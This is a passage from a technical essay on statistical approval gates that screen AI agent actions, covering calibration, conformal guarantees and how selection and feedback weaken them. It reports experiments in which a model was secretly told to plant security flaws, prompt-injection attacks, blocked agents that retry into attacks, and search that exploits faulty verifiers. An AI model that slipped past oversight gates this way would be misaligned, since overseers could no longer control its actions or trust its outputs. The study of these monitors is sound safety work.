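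Suppose a reviewer gives a valid piece of code a score of 2 without noticing that it has a security flaw. The reviewer then gives −7 to a second piece that seems the same except for a flaw that they do notice. The flaw must be worth −9 to this reviewer, so the first piece also deserves −7. If the reviewer never noticed a flaw in any code, the scores would contain no information about how bad flaws are, and would even be compatible with values that *reward* security flaws, as Lang and Forré show in a similar example. Their general condition is that the combinations of features that reviewers believe they see must be varied enough to reconstruct, by adding and scaling, every combination that can really occur. Reviewers must therefore notice each kind of problem sometimes, though not every time.

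The proposal makes the strong assumption that the reviewer's values add up across features without interacting. The system must also know the reviewer's beliefs, or have a richer model from which a linear formula could recover both the reviewer's concepts and beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a capable AI model for the real features. For the reviewer's beliefs, they would use the same model with an instruction to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier and less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the work is theoretical, with no experiments. If the proposal worked, a gate could predict whether a reviewer who understood an action would reject it, but it would still miss harms that no reviewer ever notices.

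### Calibrated forecasts that mislead reviewers

When a gate sends an action to a person, it can also show them the predicted probability of rejection. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a perfectly calibrated forecast can still lead a sensible person to worse decisions than the available information allows. By "sensible" they mean someone who never becomes less likely to stop the action as the forecast or their own suspicion rises.

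In an invented example, a predictor gives 1,000 actions a 1% forecast and another 1,000 a 4% forecast, and both forecasts are calibrated. Before seeing the forecast, the reviewer is either worried or not.

| Forecast | Reviewer worried | Reviewer not worried |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 actions, 8 bad (8%) | 900 actions, 2 bad (0.2%) |
| 4% | 600 actions, 24 bad (4%) | 400 actions, 16 bad (4%) |

When the reviewer is worried, the risk is higher if the forecast is low. This could happen if the reviewer knows something the forecast doesn't reflect, such as that a folder holds the only copy of some data. When the forecast is higher, at 4%, the worry adds no information. If a bad action causes 20 times as much loss as a stop, the best policy stops only actions with a risk above 5%, which here are the 100 in the top left cell. A sensible reviewer who stops those must also stop the 600 below them,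 where the forecast is higher. The best policy has a total loss equal to that of 940 stops. A sensible reviewer does best by allowing everything, for a loss equal to that of 1,000 stops.

This happens because the forecast is calibrated on average but not within each level of the reviewer's own confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a forecast *human-aligned* if the actual risk never falls when the forecast or the person's own suspicion rises. They prove that a forecast is human-aligned if it is multicalibrated across levels of human confidence. At a gate, the reviewer would give a first opinion and then see a forecast calibrated for people who hold that opinion. In the example, the worried reviewer would see 8% and 4% instead of 1% and 4%.

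They analysed 15,063 real judgments by 471 people on four tasks, such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. On average, people's confidence moved with the classifier's, whatever they had thought beforehand. They did better on every task with the classifier's advice than without it, but they outperformed the classifier only at recognizing cities, the task with the least misalignment. This suggests that alignment helps, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so they cannot establish the cause. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) later varied alignment directly in a card game with 703 participants. People made better decisions when alignment was higher, and multicalibrating the forecasts to their own confidence improved both alignment and decisions.

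A gate that decides by itself needs calibration but not human-alignment, because the forecast is the only input to its decision. When the gate refers actions to a person, human-alignment requires separate calibration data for each level of the reviewer's confidence. If bad actions are rare, a developer may have enough data for only two levels, worried and not worried.

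## Choosing the tolerance from data with a stated guarantee

The cost-loss rule sets the tolerance at *C*/*L*, which is right only if events forecast at 0.5% happen 0.5% of the time. A developer who doubts this can choose the tolerance from labelled examples instead, using the predictor's output only to rank actions from safe to risky. The developer counts how many errors the gate would have made at each possible tolerance on a *calibration set*, a set of labelled examples kept apart from training, and uses statistical theory to turn those counts into a limit on future errors. The limit holds even if every forecast is ten times too low. It also holds for a poor predictor, but the gate then stops more work.

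It matters which error rate the guarantee limits. At a tolerance of 0.5%, CLEARING's gate lets through 9 bad actions. They are 0.1% of the 9,000 actions it allows, 9% of the 100 bad actions, and 0.09% of the 10,000 proposed actions. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones, limits the last rate, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful and carried out. If 1% of proposed actions are bad, a gate that allows everything still meets a limit slightly above 1%.

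### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the overseer carefully reviews *n* randomly chosen actions that the gate allowed, and finds none of them bad. If the true share of bad actions were *R*, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − *R*)ⁿ. The highest *R* for which this chance is still at least 5% is

*R* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So 300 clean reviews show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of allowed actions are bad, and it takes 3,000 to show 0.1%. If the sample contains one bad action, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is 6.3/*n*.

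These are best cases, since a large sample will usually contain some bad actions even if the gate is good. If 0.05% of allowed actions are bad and the developer wants to show that the share is below 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 will contain no bad actions only 22% of the time. The developer should plan for about 12,000 reviews, which would typically find 6 bad actions and give a limit just under 0.1%. A gate like CLEARING's, where exactly 0.1% of allowed actions are bad, would fail the test about 95% of the time, however many actions the overseer reviewed.

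### Selective evaluation

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, apply this reasoning to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. In *selective evaluation*, the judge answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, and the procedure limits how often its answers disagree with the majority of human annotators. In a gate, answering corresponds to allowing an action, and a disagreement corresponds to allowing a bad one. The procedure has three steps:

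1. The developer chooses a target error rate *α* and a probability *δ* that the procedure itself may fail.
2. Starting with the strictest threshold, the developer counts the calibration examples that the judge would answer and the disagreements among them. From these counts, an exact binomial formula gives an upper limit on the true error rate with confidence 1 − *δ*. With no disagreements and *δ* = 5%, this is the 3/*n* limit.
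3. If the limit is at or below *α*, the developer moves to the next, looser threshold and repeats the test. At the first failure, the search stops and the developer keeps the last threshold that passed.

With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the threshold chosen from the calibration set keeps the share of the judge's answers that are wrong at or below *α*. The proof assumes that calibration examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tried a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on the outputs of some chatbots and testing on the outputs of others. The judge still reached its target in more than 90% of runs.

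Testing the thresholds in a fixed order limits the chance that the developer picks one that passed only by luck. If the developer instead tested 200 thresholds and kept the most convenient one that passed, every unacceptable threshold among them would be another chance for error. In a fixed sequence that stops at the first failure, the procedure can select an unacceptable threshold only if the *first* unacceptable one passes its test, which happens with probability at most *δ*. The first threshold in the sequence must also admit enough examples. With *α* and *δ* both at 10%, passing requires at least 22 answers even if none are wrong, so starting with a threshold that admits fewer would end the search immediately and leave the judge answering nothing.

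Jung and colleagues tested the method on TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between pairs of summaries. They set a target of 90% agreement, with 500 calibration examples and *δ* = 10%, and repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. A small model, Mistral-7B, judged first and passed the cases it was unsure about to GPT-3.5-turbo, which passed its own doubtful cases to GPT-4-turbo. They allowed each model's threshold a failure probability of at most *δ*/3, so the total was at most 10%.

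| When the judge answers | Share of cases answered | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 answers when its own probability is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 answers above the threshold that gave under 10% errors on the calibration set | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models answer above thresholds that passed the tests | 55.7% | 90.8% |

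The third rule fails about half the time because it leaves no margin for sampling error. If a single judge answers 280 of the 500 calibration examples, this rule accepts up to 27 disagreements, while the test at *δ* = 10% accepts only 21, or 7.5%. In this experiment, the margin only slightly reduced the number of cases answered.

The guarantee holds for any measure of confidence, but a better measure lets the judge answer more cases. To get a better measure, Jung and colleagues introduced *simulated annotators*. They prompt the model five times, each time with five example preferences from a different human annotator, and average the five resulting probabilities. On TL;DR this reduced GPT-4-turbo's expected calibration error from 0.196 to 0.039. With random labels in place of the annotators' own, the error still fell to 0.079, so most of the gain came from averaging several prompts rather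 than from simulating different people. The resulting confidence still tracked human disagreement. On a set of chatbot conversations, an average of 90% of annotators sided with the majority on cases the judges answered, compared with 82% on cases they declined.

### Newer judges and a weaker guarantee

The models in that experiment are out of date, but the procedure can be used with any judge. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, reran it with newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and a target of 85% agreement. With simulated annotators, the judges should have reached the target in about 90% of runs. They did on two of four datasets, but reached it in only 73.6% of runs on TL;DR and 46.9% on HH-RLHF, which covers preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Jin and colleagues attribute such failures to cases where higher confidence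 does not mean fewer disagreements. They trained a small network to rank the cases better, which raised the two success rates to 79.2% and 51.6%.

Poor ranking probably isn't the full explanation. The argument for the fixed sequence doesn't require errors to increase steadily as the threshold loosens. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) makes the same point, adding that a steady increase matters only for interpretation and for the power of the tests. Poor ranking should make the search stop early and the judge answer fewer cases. Some runs will miss the target because the test sample is finite, but a valid test on randomly split data should almost never produce the 0% success rate that Jin and colleagues report on HH-RLHF when the judges used their raw probabilities. The experiment probably departed from the theorem's conditions, so a developer who relies on such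 a guarantee should check it on held-out data.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that needs less data. For each threshold, the procedure computes a total over the calibration examples that the judge would answer, subtracting *α* for each correct answer and adding 1 − *α* for each error. At a 10% target, one error therefore cancels nine correct answers. The developer takes the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With no errors, this requires 10 answers, compared with 22 for selective evaluation at *δ* = 10%.

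The guarantee covers only the *average* error rate over possible calibration sets. In tests with a 10% target, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%, so close to the limit that many of the 1,000 individual splits probably exceeded it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the choice, for safety monitors, between this kind of guarantee and one that holds with high probability, which requires a more cautious threshold and usually more calibration data. A developer who calibrates a gate once and then uses it for a year has good reason to choose the high-probability guarantee.

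Badshah and colleagues also use a simpler measure of confidence, asking the judge twice with the order of the two texts swapped and averaging the probabilities. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, this gave a 14-billion-parameter model an area under the ROC curve of 0.78, compared with 0.60 using simulated annotators. Coverage still depended heavily on the target error rate. At 10%, the judges answered between 25% and 54% of the MT-Bench cases. At 5%, which is still far above the error rate a gate needs, the weakest judge answered 2% and the largest 7%.

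An unsure judge can look for more evidence before declining to decide. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge first searches the web and sets a case aside for human review only if it is still unsure. A gate could likewise run a command in a sandbox before interrupting anyone. No such procedure makes the human labels correct. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which also guarantees agreement with people, warns against reading its guarantees as certificates of correctness.

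### A guarantee on the miss rate

Selective evaluation and *SCOPE* both limit the share of errors among accepted cases. For a gate, this is the share of allowed actions that are bad. FLAT's gate kept that share below 2% but let every bad action through. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) instead limits the miss rate, which is the share of bad actions that the gate allows.

The method is a case of *conformal risk control*, which picks the loosest setting whose average loss on the calibration examples, after a correction for one unseen case, stays within a target. Ray calibrates only on bad actions. The developer collects *n* of them, has the predictor score each one, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate *τ*, the gate stops every action that scores at or above the *k*-th lowest of these scores, where

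*k* = ⌊(*n* + 1)*τ*⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. If *k* is 0, no threshold qualifies and the gate blocks everything.

The proof uses ranks. Suppose a new bad action comes from the same source as the *n* in the calibration set, so that nobody could tell from the scores which of the *n* + 1 is new. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among them. The gate misses the new action only if its score is below the *k*-th lowest of the others, which puts it among the *k* lowest of all *n* + 1. The probability of that is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), and therefore at most *τ*. With 39 bad actions in the calibration set and a 5% target, *k* is 2, so the gate stops every action that scores at least as high as the second-lowest-scoring of them.

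The proof mainly assumes *label-conditional exchangeability*, meaning that the bad actions in the calibration set are interchangeable with the bad actions the agent will propose. It doesn't use calibrated forecasts or a known base rate. The guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets.

### Twenty-three judges and 35 bad actions

Ray tested the rule with 23 language models and dedicated safety classifiers as predictors. The test items came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Ray treated its 97 user tasks as acceptable and the attackers' 35 goals as bad. Ray randomly split the items in half 500 times, each time using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it.

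At a 5% target, all 23 gates blocked everything because each half of the data had too few bad actions. Half of 35 is 17 or 18, so (*n* + 1)*τ* is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 or 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, and both round down to 0. Even a perfect predictor would have had to block everything. Each half needed at least 19 bad actions, since 20 × 0.05 = 1, so it was one or two short.

At a 10% target, the same calculation gives 1.8 or 1.9, which rounds down to 1, so the gate blocks every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring bad action. One bad action that looks harmless can therefore lower the threshold. With Gemma-2-9B, the gate missed 1% of bad actions and wrongly blocked 78% of acceptable ones. Without tied scores, the expected miss rate would be about 5%. The judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so the observed rate was probably lower because of ties among the lowest scores. At a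 20% target, the observed miss rate was 13.8%, but the upper end of its uncertainty range was 26.4%, too high to confirm the target.

More data removes the first obstacle but not the second, as two other tests by Ray suggest. All three rows use a 10% target.

| Test items | Predictor | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 hand-picked tool calls | Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 3% |
| AgentHarm: 176 harmful and 176 benign tasks | Command A | 3% | 38% |
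| AgentDojo: 35 attack goals and 97 user tasks | Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 78% |

Half of the AgentHarm data contains 88 harmful tasks, which gives a *k* of 8, so a single odd example no longer determines the threshold. The gate still blocked more than a third of benign tasks, because the predictor gave many of them higher scores than some harmful ones. On the hand-picked tool calls, the predictor separated harmful calls from benign ones almost perfectly, so meeting the guarantee required blocking very few benign calls.

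The AgentDojo figures probably understate what a predictor could do in a real gate. The predictors saw only the text of each instruction, not who had given it. An instruction to send a payment may be fine from a user but an attack from a web page. In a separate test, Ray showed models identical actions and varied only whether the instruction came from the user or a tool's output. A 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized version the higher score in 116 of 123 pairs. A developer should therefore give the predictor this context before paying for more labels.

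### How many bad actions a guarantee needs

The same arithmetic gives the minimum number of labelled bad actions for any target. The middle column uses Ray's rule, which limits the average miss rate. The last column applies the clean-record calculation to bad actions to give a limit that holds with 95% confidence.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Bad actions needed, on average | Bad actions needed, with 95% confidence |
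|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

With 99 bad actions and the threshold at their lowest score, the true miss rate averages 1% across calibration sets, but it exceeds 1% in about 37% of them and 3% in about 5%. Using the minimum number of examples puts the threshold at this lowest score, where it is most likely to block acceptable work. A developer who wants a more permissive gate with the same guarantee needs several times as many examples.

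Agents take many actions in a row, so the requirement for each action must be stricter. To keep the probability of allowing *any* bad action during a task of *H* steps below *δ*, Ray sets the target miss rate for each step at *δ*/*H*, so that the failure probabilities add up to at most *δ*. If *δ* is 1% and the task has 100 steps, the target for each step is 0.01%, and the developer needs 9,999 labelled bad actions. If 1% of proposed actions are bad, finding that many by random review means checking about a million actions. Writing or generating bad actions takes less work, but the guarantee then covers only bad actions like the ones the developer thought of.

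The number is so large because the proof allows for the worst case, in which the agent proposes a bad action at every step. If a 100-step task instead contains one bad action on average, a miss rate of 1% is enough to meet the budget, and 99 labelled examples are sufficient.

Ray proves another version that avoids the division by *H* by using whole tasks as calibration examples. For a 1% budget, the developer needs at least 99 fully labelled tasks and a threshold at which the gate would have allowed nothing bad in any of them. If all 99 tasks happen to contain no bad actions, every threshold qualifies, including the loosest, which allows every action. The guarantee still holds, because 99 tasks in a row without a bad action are likely only if tasks with bad actions are rare.

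Both shortcuts need less data because they rely on the agent to keep proposing bad actions as rarely as before. An attack, a new version of the agent, or the gate itself can change that. In Ray's repeated runs with a live gate, some blocked agents went on to carry out attacks that they had not carried out without it. The 9,999 examples protect against a rise in the number of bad actions, but not against new kinds.

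Dividing actions into groups multiplies the number of labelled examples required, because each group needs its own. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies conformal risk control separately to different parts of an agent's tool calls, such as the fields that matter most for security. With *n* examples in a group, the method cannot guarantee a risk below 1/(*n* + 1), so the developer must merge small groups or block their actions. Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% for irreversible deletions therefore takes at least 99 labelled examples from that group.

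When calibration data are too scarce, a gate with a miss-rate guarantee blocks everything, while one that limits the false-block rate blocks nothing. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, and limits how often the monitor abstains without good reason. A 1% target required calibration data from 99 engines, but only 50 were available, so no finite threshold qualified and the monitor never abstained. A developer who limits the false-block rate needs to check for this, because a gate that has stopped blocking can be mistaken for an efficient one.

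### Correcting the gate after each mistake

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do without a calibration set. Their method, *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, adjusts the agent's caution while it works. At each step the agent has several candidate actions, including a safe default *a*₀ such as doing nothing, and gives each action *a* a usefulness score *U*(*a*). Several weaker models also score every candidate. The penalty for an action is the total difference between these scores and the scores of the default:

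Δ(*a*) = Σᵢ |*qᵢ*(*a*) − *qᵢ*(*a*₀)|,

where *qᵢ* is the score from the *i*-th reviewing model. The agent takes the action with the highest *U*(*a*) − *λ*Δ(*a*), where the weight *λ* determines how much the penalty counts. The reviewing models don't have to agree on what is good, as long as a harmful action changes their scores.

After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

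new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(loss − *α*),

where *α* is the target rate of bad actions and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *α* = 5% and *η* = 0.3, a bad action with a loss of 1 raises *λ* by 0.285, and an acceptable action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen acceptable actions therefore cancel one bad one, which is how the long-run rate stays at one in twenty.

Let *λ*\* be a weight so high that the agent always chooses the safe default, and *λ*₀ the starting weight. After *T* steps, the average loss is at most

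*α* + ((*λ*\* − *λ*₀)/*η* + 1)/*T*.

The proof adds up the updates to the weight. Each loss raises the weight. Once the weight passes *λ*\*, the agent takes only the safe default, so losses stop and the weight falls. The weight therefore never gets far above *λ*\*, which limits the total loss. This bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, so the future need not resemble the past. It requires a default that is always safe, reviewing models that give every other action a nonzero penalty, and a way to observe losses. Overman and Bayati show that a bounded delay in observing losses adds a term that shrinks with time, but a consistent bias in the observations can permanently shift the long-run rate.

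The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches at different effort levels. In about half the cases, they secretly told it to put a security flaw in the high-effort patch. The low-effort patch was always written honestly and served as the safe default. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch. Each instance saw only the patch and four random files.

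| Method | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the low-effort patch | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the high-effort patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of flawed patches stayed near or below their targets, as the theory predicts, but the reviewing models contributed much less than the table suggests. Choosing the high-effort patch at random 9% of the time, and the low-effort patch otherwise, would also have let through 5% flawed patches and would have solved about 13.5% of the problems. The ten reviewers improved on this by about two problems in 300, and on a similar random choice at the 25% target by about four. The method met its targets mostly by limiting how often it used the riskier patch, and it had little ability to tell flawed patches from sound ones.

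The reviewers were more useful in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting others. In one game, an agent with no penalty committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned an average reward of 54.0. Always taking the safest option earned 35.0. With a 15% target, the violation rate fell to 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. Randomly mixing the unpenalized agent with the safest-option policy to get the same violation rate would have earned about 46. With a 5% target, the rate was 6.2%, which exceeded the target because 100 steps were too few for the initial excess to average out.

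### Why this does not suit irreversible harm

A system that learns from losses can't adjust until some have occurred. Suppose *λ*\* is 3, the weight starts at 0, *η* is 0.3 and the target is 1%. The guarantee then allows up to 12 bad actions in the first 100 steps. Overman and Bayati give an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action and a harmful one that it rates as more useful. The agent keeps taking the harmful action until the weight has grown enough to outweigh the advantage, which with these numbers means 11 times in a row. The system learns quickly and does little harm if the action is formatting an email badly, but if it is deleting the only copy of a customer database, the serious harm occurs the first time, before the system has learned to avoid it.

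A cautious starting weight only postpones the problem. Every step without a loss lowers the weight a little, so the system becomes steadily more permissive until a loss occurs. In the example, the agent would then keep taking the harmful action about once every 100 steps indefinitely, in line with its 1% target. Setting the target to zero would stop the weight from falling, but the system could then never loosen after becoming too strict. Overman and Bayati say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should work alongside checks on individual actions.

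The update works best when someone can notice mistakes soon and undo them easily, as with edits to files under version control. For irreversible actions, the evidence has to be collected before the action runs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this by setting its control parameter before deployment, using data from a policy already known to be safe. A gate could also hold back proposals at random, as in Christiano's coin flip, and learn from the overseer's verdicts on them. A rejected proposal then counts as a loss without doing any damage, but the overseer has to review enough proposals to find the rare bad ones.

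## How selection, feedback and unfamiliar situations undo calibration

A calibrated forecast is right on average over some collection of actions, and a threshold chosen from labelled examples has a guarantee only for further actions from the same source. The agent's actions can stop matching that collection if it prefers some allowed actions to others, tries something else after being blocked, changes through further training, or meets a kind of work that nobody labelled.

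### An agent that chooses among allowed actions

CLEARING gives 9,000 of 10,000 possible actions a 0.1% chance of rejection, and 9 of the 9,000 are bad. Suppose the 9,000 are alternatives, and the agent carries out only the 10 with the highest payoff instead of every allowed action, as in the earlier examples. If payoff is unrelated to badness, those 10 contain 0.01 bad actions on average, as forecast. But if 5 of the 9 bad actions are among the 10 with the highest payoff, half of what the agent does is bad, even though each action had a forecast of 0.1% and the predictor is still perfectly calibrated over the 9,000.

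A link between payoff and badness is plausible because overseers often object to shortcuts. Deleting a failing test takes less time than fixing the bug, and using someone else's password takes less time than requesting access. The predictor may recognize most shortcuts, allowing the gate to stop them, but the few it misses remain available and have a higher payoff than the honest alternatives.

Bayes' rule shows how much selection a gate can absorb:

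odds of bad among chosen actions = odds of bad among allowed actions × (share of bad ones chosen / share of acceptable ones chosen).

Here the odds of bad to acceptable actions among those allowed are 9 to 8,991, or 1 to 999. The agent chooses 5 of the 9 bad actions and 5 of the 8,991 acceptable ones. The first share is 999 times the second, so the odds among chosen actions are 1 to 1. With CLEARING's gate, this ratio can reach only about 5 before the share of bad actions exceeds a tolerance of 0.5%. If bad actions already make up just under 0.5% of those a gate allows, a ratio slightly above 1 is enough to exceed the tolerance.

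A developer can catch this problem by checking the actions the agent chooses instead of a random sample of those available. Ten random actions from the 9,000 would contain no bad ones 99% of the time, while the ten chosen actions contain five. The developer can then use multicalibration to recalibrate high-payoff actions as a separate group. The forecast for those actions rises to about 50%, so the gate stops them and the agent turns to its next ten options. Only four bad actions are left, but if higher-payoff actions are still more likely to be bad, those four are probably near the top of the new list. The developer therefore has to repeat the check, ideally before any of the chosen actions run.

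### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described the general effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, even if the estimation errors average zero. This is because an option is more likely to be picked when its value is overestimated. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 such options it would average about 2.0, and with 75 about 2.4.

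*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for systems that test several proposed changes and keep the one that measures best. If the measurements use fresh data, the measured gain of the best of *K* candidates overstates its true gain by

(1 − *h*²) *σ* *κ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured effects, *h*² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and *κ* is how far the best of *K* candidates lies above the average, in standard deviations. With 75 candidates and half the variance due to noise, the overstatement is about 1.2 standard deviations. Better measurement reduces it, and a wider search increases it.

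A filter that accepts only good-looking candidates adds a bias even when there is just one candidate. Suppose a change does damage of size *e*, and the measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of *e*. The measurement is right on average, but the system accepts the change only if it measures as an improvement. This happens 16% of the time, and the measurement is then too favourable by 1.53*e* on average, so a loss of *e* looks like a gain of about half of *e*. A gate is exposed to this effect when most of the proposals it receives are bad, because those that pass are the ones with the most favourable errors.

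Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the option with the highest estimate may still be the best one available, and that the mistake is to expect a payoff as high as its estimate. This is less reassuring for a gate, which compares each forecast with a fixed tolerance and so can let an action go ahead only because its risk was underestimated.

Gelman notes that his work and Smith and Winkler's both correct the estimates with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which pulls each estimate towards the average of similar cases, more strongly when there is less evidence. For a gate, this would raise a 0.1% forecast based on a few examples towards the base rate of 1%. The correction suits random errors, but a predictor can also be wrong in the same direction every time.

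*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how an optimizer can select an action for which a model that is accurate on average is badly wrong. In one example, a treatment's benefit rises in proportion to its dose up to a peak, then falls to zero at the maximum dose. Suppose the peak is at 99% of the maximum dose and an analyst has unlimited data from randomly chosen doses. A straight line fits these data almost perfectly, with an average squared error of at most 0.33% of the squared peak benefit. But an optimizer using that line would choose the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5% of the peak and the true benefit is zero. A second model trained the same way on separate data would produce the same line, so comparing the two would not reveal the error.

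Bastani and colleagues count the line as well calibrated because it is nearly always right. By the strict definition, it is not calibrated at its highest predictions, but these cover so few doses that the error would barely change an average over all the data. An audit of a gate can miss a rare group of actions whose forecasts are far too low for the same reason.

They also simulated assigning refugees to cities, in a simulation where no assignment could produce more employment than a random one. A standard method, which uses a predictive model both to choose the assignments and to evaluate them, still reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching, from methods of this type, range from 22% to 75%. Real matching may still increase employment, and Bastani and colleagues report that one of the research groups has since established gains without relying on a model's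 predictions.

They recommend evaluating a decision rule on outcomes from randomly assigned decisions. For a gate, the equivalent is to take a random sample of the actions the agent chose and count the overseer's verdicts on them. Adding up the predictor's forecasts instead would repeat any errors the agent had exploited.

### A robot that chooses among 75 movements

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a wider search in a simulated robot. A control model proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A checking program, the *verifier*, simulated each one and scored it for safety and task progress, and the robot carried out the movement with the best combined score. The researchers deliberately gave the verifier one of three faults: it misjudged the positions of objects, with random errors of about 10 cm in each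 direction, simulated an arm that responded too weakly, or simulated one that responded too strongly.

The most striking result comes from five tasks involving people, run with the verifier that simulated too strong an arm. When the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, the share of episodes with a safety violation rose from 10% to 18%. Chance could easily produce that difference, which is 5 versus 9 episodes out of 50, and the researchers picked these five tasks after seeing the results. With 18 runs per task instead of 10, the share rose from 13% to 20%.

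Across the full set of 60 cases, however, searching with a faulty verifier did not make the robot more dangerous on average. Averaged over the three faults, violations fell from 10.3% with a single candidate to 9.1% with 75, whereas with a faultless verifier they fell to 4.5%. The faults therefore removed about four-fifths of the safety gain from searching.

One analysis closely resembles an approval gate. The researchers took saved decisions made with the position errors, discarded every candidate that the verifier predicted to be unsafe, and selected the remaining one with the best task score. This rule selected an unsafe movement at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. Part of the rise may come from decisions at which the filter would have stopped the robot if there had been fewer candidates. With 5, it rejected every candidate at 268 decisions, which the count leaves out,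 whereas with 75 at least one always passed. An agent that can keep generating proposals can get past a gate in the same way, without understanding the predictor.

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler one is to search less aggressively, by picking a candidate at random but making high-scoring ones more likely to be picked. At the best of four settings, this reduced violations from 7.8% to 5.2% for the weak-arm fault and from 9.5% to 7.2% for the strong-arm fault. The improvement for the position errors was smaller.

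The other remedy, called calibration, refits the two weights that determine how much safety and progress count in the combined score. Despite the name, it does not adjust probabilities to match observed frequencies. In the group of five tasks, it left 2 violations in 50 episodes with 75 candidates, compared with 6 for the softer search alone and 9 for the original method. Results were mixed over the wider set of cases.

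| Fault in the verifier | Violations, softer search with original weights | Violations, softer search with refitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in object positions | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Arm too weak | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Arm too strong | 5.4% | 4.4% |

The fitting procedure gave the safety score a weight of zero for the position errors, so predicted violations had no effect on the robot's choices. Refitting can show that a safety prediction is useless for choosing between candidates, but can't add the information the prediction lacks.

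### Blocking an action changes the next one

A gate also affects which actions it has to evaluate later. After a block, an agent may give up, find an acceptable route, or try something worse. Ray proves that we cannot tell which will happen from error rates measured without a live gate.

The proof compares two systems that each take two steps. In an illustrative case, the first action is bad 1% of the time in both systems, and the predictor gives every action the same score. If the gate allows the first action, the second is always acceptable. Recordings made without a gate and the predictor's error rates therefore look the same for both systems. But if the gate blocks the first action, the agent in system A always proposes an acceptable action next, while the agent in system B proposes a bad one half the time.

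A gate that blocks only the first action makes A safe but lets a bad action through in half of B's runs. To make B safe, a gate must block both actions, which stops an average of 1.49 acceptable actions per run, compared with 0.99 in A. No statistical method can detect this difference from recordings and test scores, because they are identical for both systems.

Feedback also changes the best tolerance. Let *D* be the extra loss to expect later if the gate stops the current action instead of allowing it. Stopping then costs *C* + *D*, so the gate should stop the action when

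*p* > (*C* + *D*)/*L*.

Ray derives a rule of this kind for models in which the effects of a block are fully known. If *L* is 200*C* and a block typically leads to one further stop, so that *D* equals *C*, the best tolerance doubles from 0.5% to 1%. If a block makes the agent more careful, *D* is negative and the tolerance should be lower. A gate can also do better if it uses the run's history. In an invented two-step model where the agent can retry, Ray limited the chance of an unsafe run to 5% and calculated the lowest possible penalty for wrongly blocked actions. It was 0.55 for a gate that used the full history, 0.86 for one that used only the current score and step, and 1.14 for one with a fixed threshold.

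Ray then tested live gates on an agent in AgentDojo, running 949 episodes with each gate and 949 without one.

| Model used as the gate | Calls gated | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented most attacks, but much of its success came from gating so many calls. If each attack needed a single call and the agent never retried, stopping 78% of calls at random would have left about 10 successful attacks. The lighter gate's improvement was not statistically significant.

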